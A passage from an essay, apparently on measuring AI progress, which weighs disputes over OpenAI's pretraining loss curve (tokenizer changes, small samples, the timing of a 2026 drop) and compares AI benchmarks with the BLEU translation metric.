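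The models kept becoming more capable in the meantime. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and its successful attempts are favoured. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss cannot measure this improvement. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's, and loss falls over time in both.

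OpenAI's held-out sample is small, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new method split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, an equally able model would have about 5% more loss per token, and GPT-4's 0.91 would become 0.96. That increase is enough to hide two years of improvement at 0.022 a year. The change would not explain the steep fall in 2026, which came long afterward.

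The timing of the fall is also disputed. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the simplest explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. If so, the recent slope is a poor guide to the future, and a straight line from 2022 to late 2026 would be better. The data cover only one company's models and less than a year of fast progress, which is too little to settle the question.

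On the evidence so far, the 2024 claim was roughly right about the recent past of one input to AI progress, but wrong as a forecast for that input. It also did not support the broader conclusion that AI had stopped improving.

### Where the comparison with BLEU is weak

BLEU's most damaging fault was that it gave low scores to good translations that didn't resemble one human text. Most of the AI tests described here don't have that fault. A model can use any method to solve a proof problem with a numerical answer or to write a program that has to run. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, so Chandra and colleagues rewrote their problems to ask for specific numbers. Two problems still left a convention unspecified, so the answer key had to accept more than one value, much as a translation test may need more than one reference.

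Of these measures, pretraining loss is the most like BLEU, because it also scores a model against text that people have already written. When a programmer could have chosen any of several names for a variable, no model can predict the choice with certainty, so some loss will always remain. Unlike BLEU, though, pretraining loss gives a model credit for assigning the right word a high probability, even if it assigned another word a slightly higher one.

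When answers can be checked automatically, developers can use the same check to train a model, so the skills that are easiest to measure are also the easiest to improve. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Theoretical physics may be an example. AI agents had solved nearly every calculation that Chandra and colleagues could set, but by October 2026 no agent had made a notable breakthrough in the field on its own. Chandra and colleagues think this is because physicists must first decide which question is worth asking, and reach a well-defined calculation only late in the work. They had no test for the ability to choose a question.
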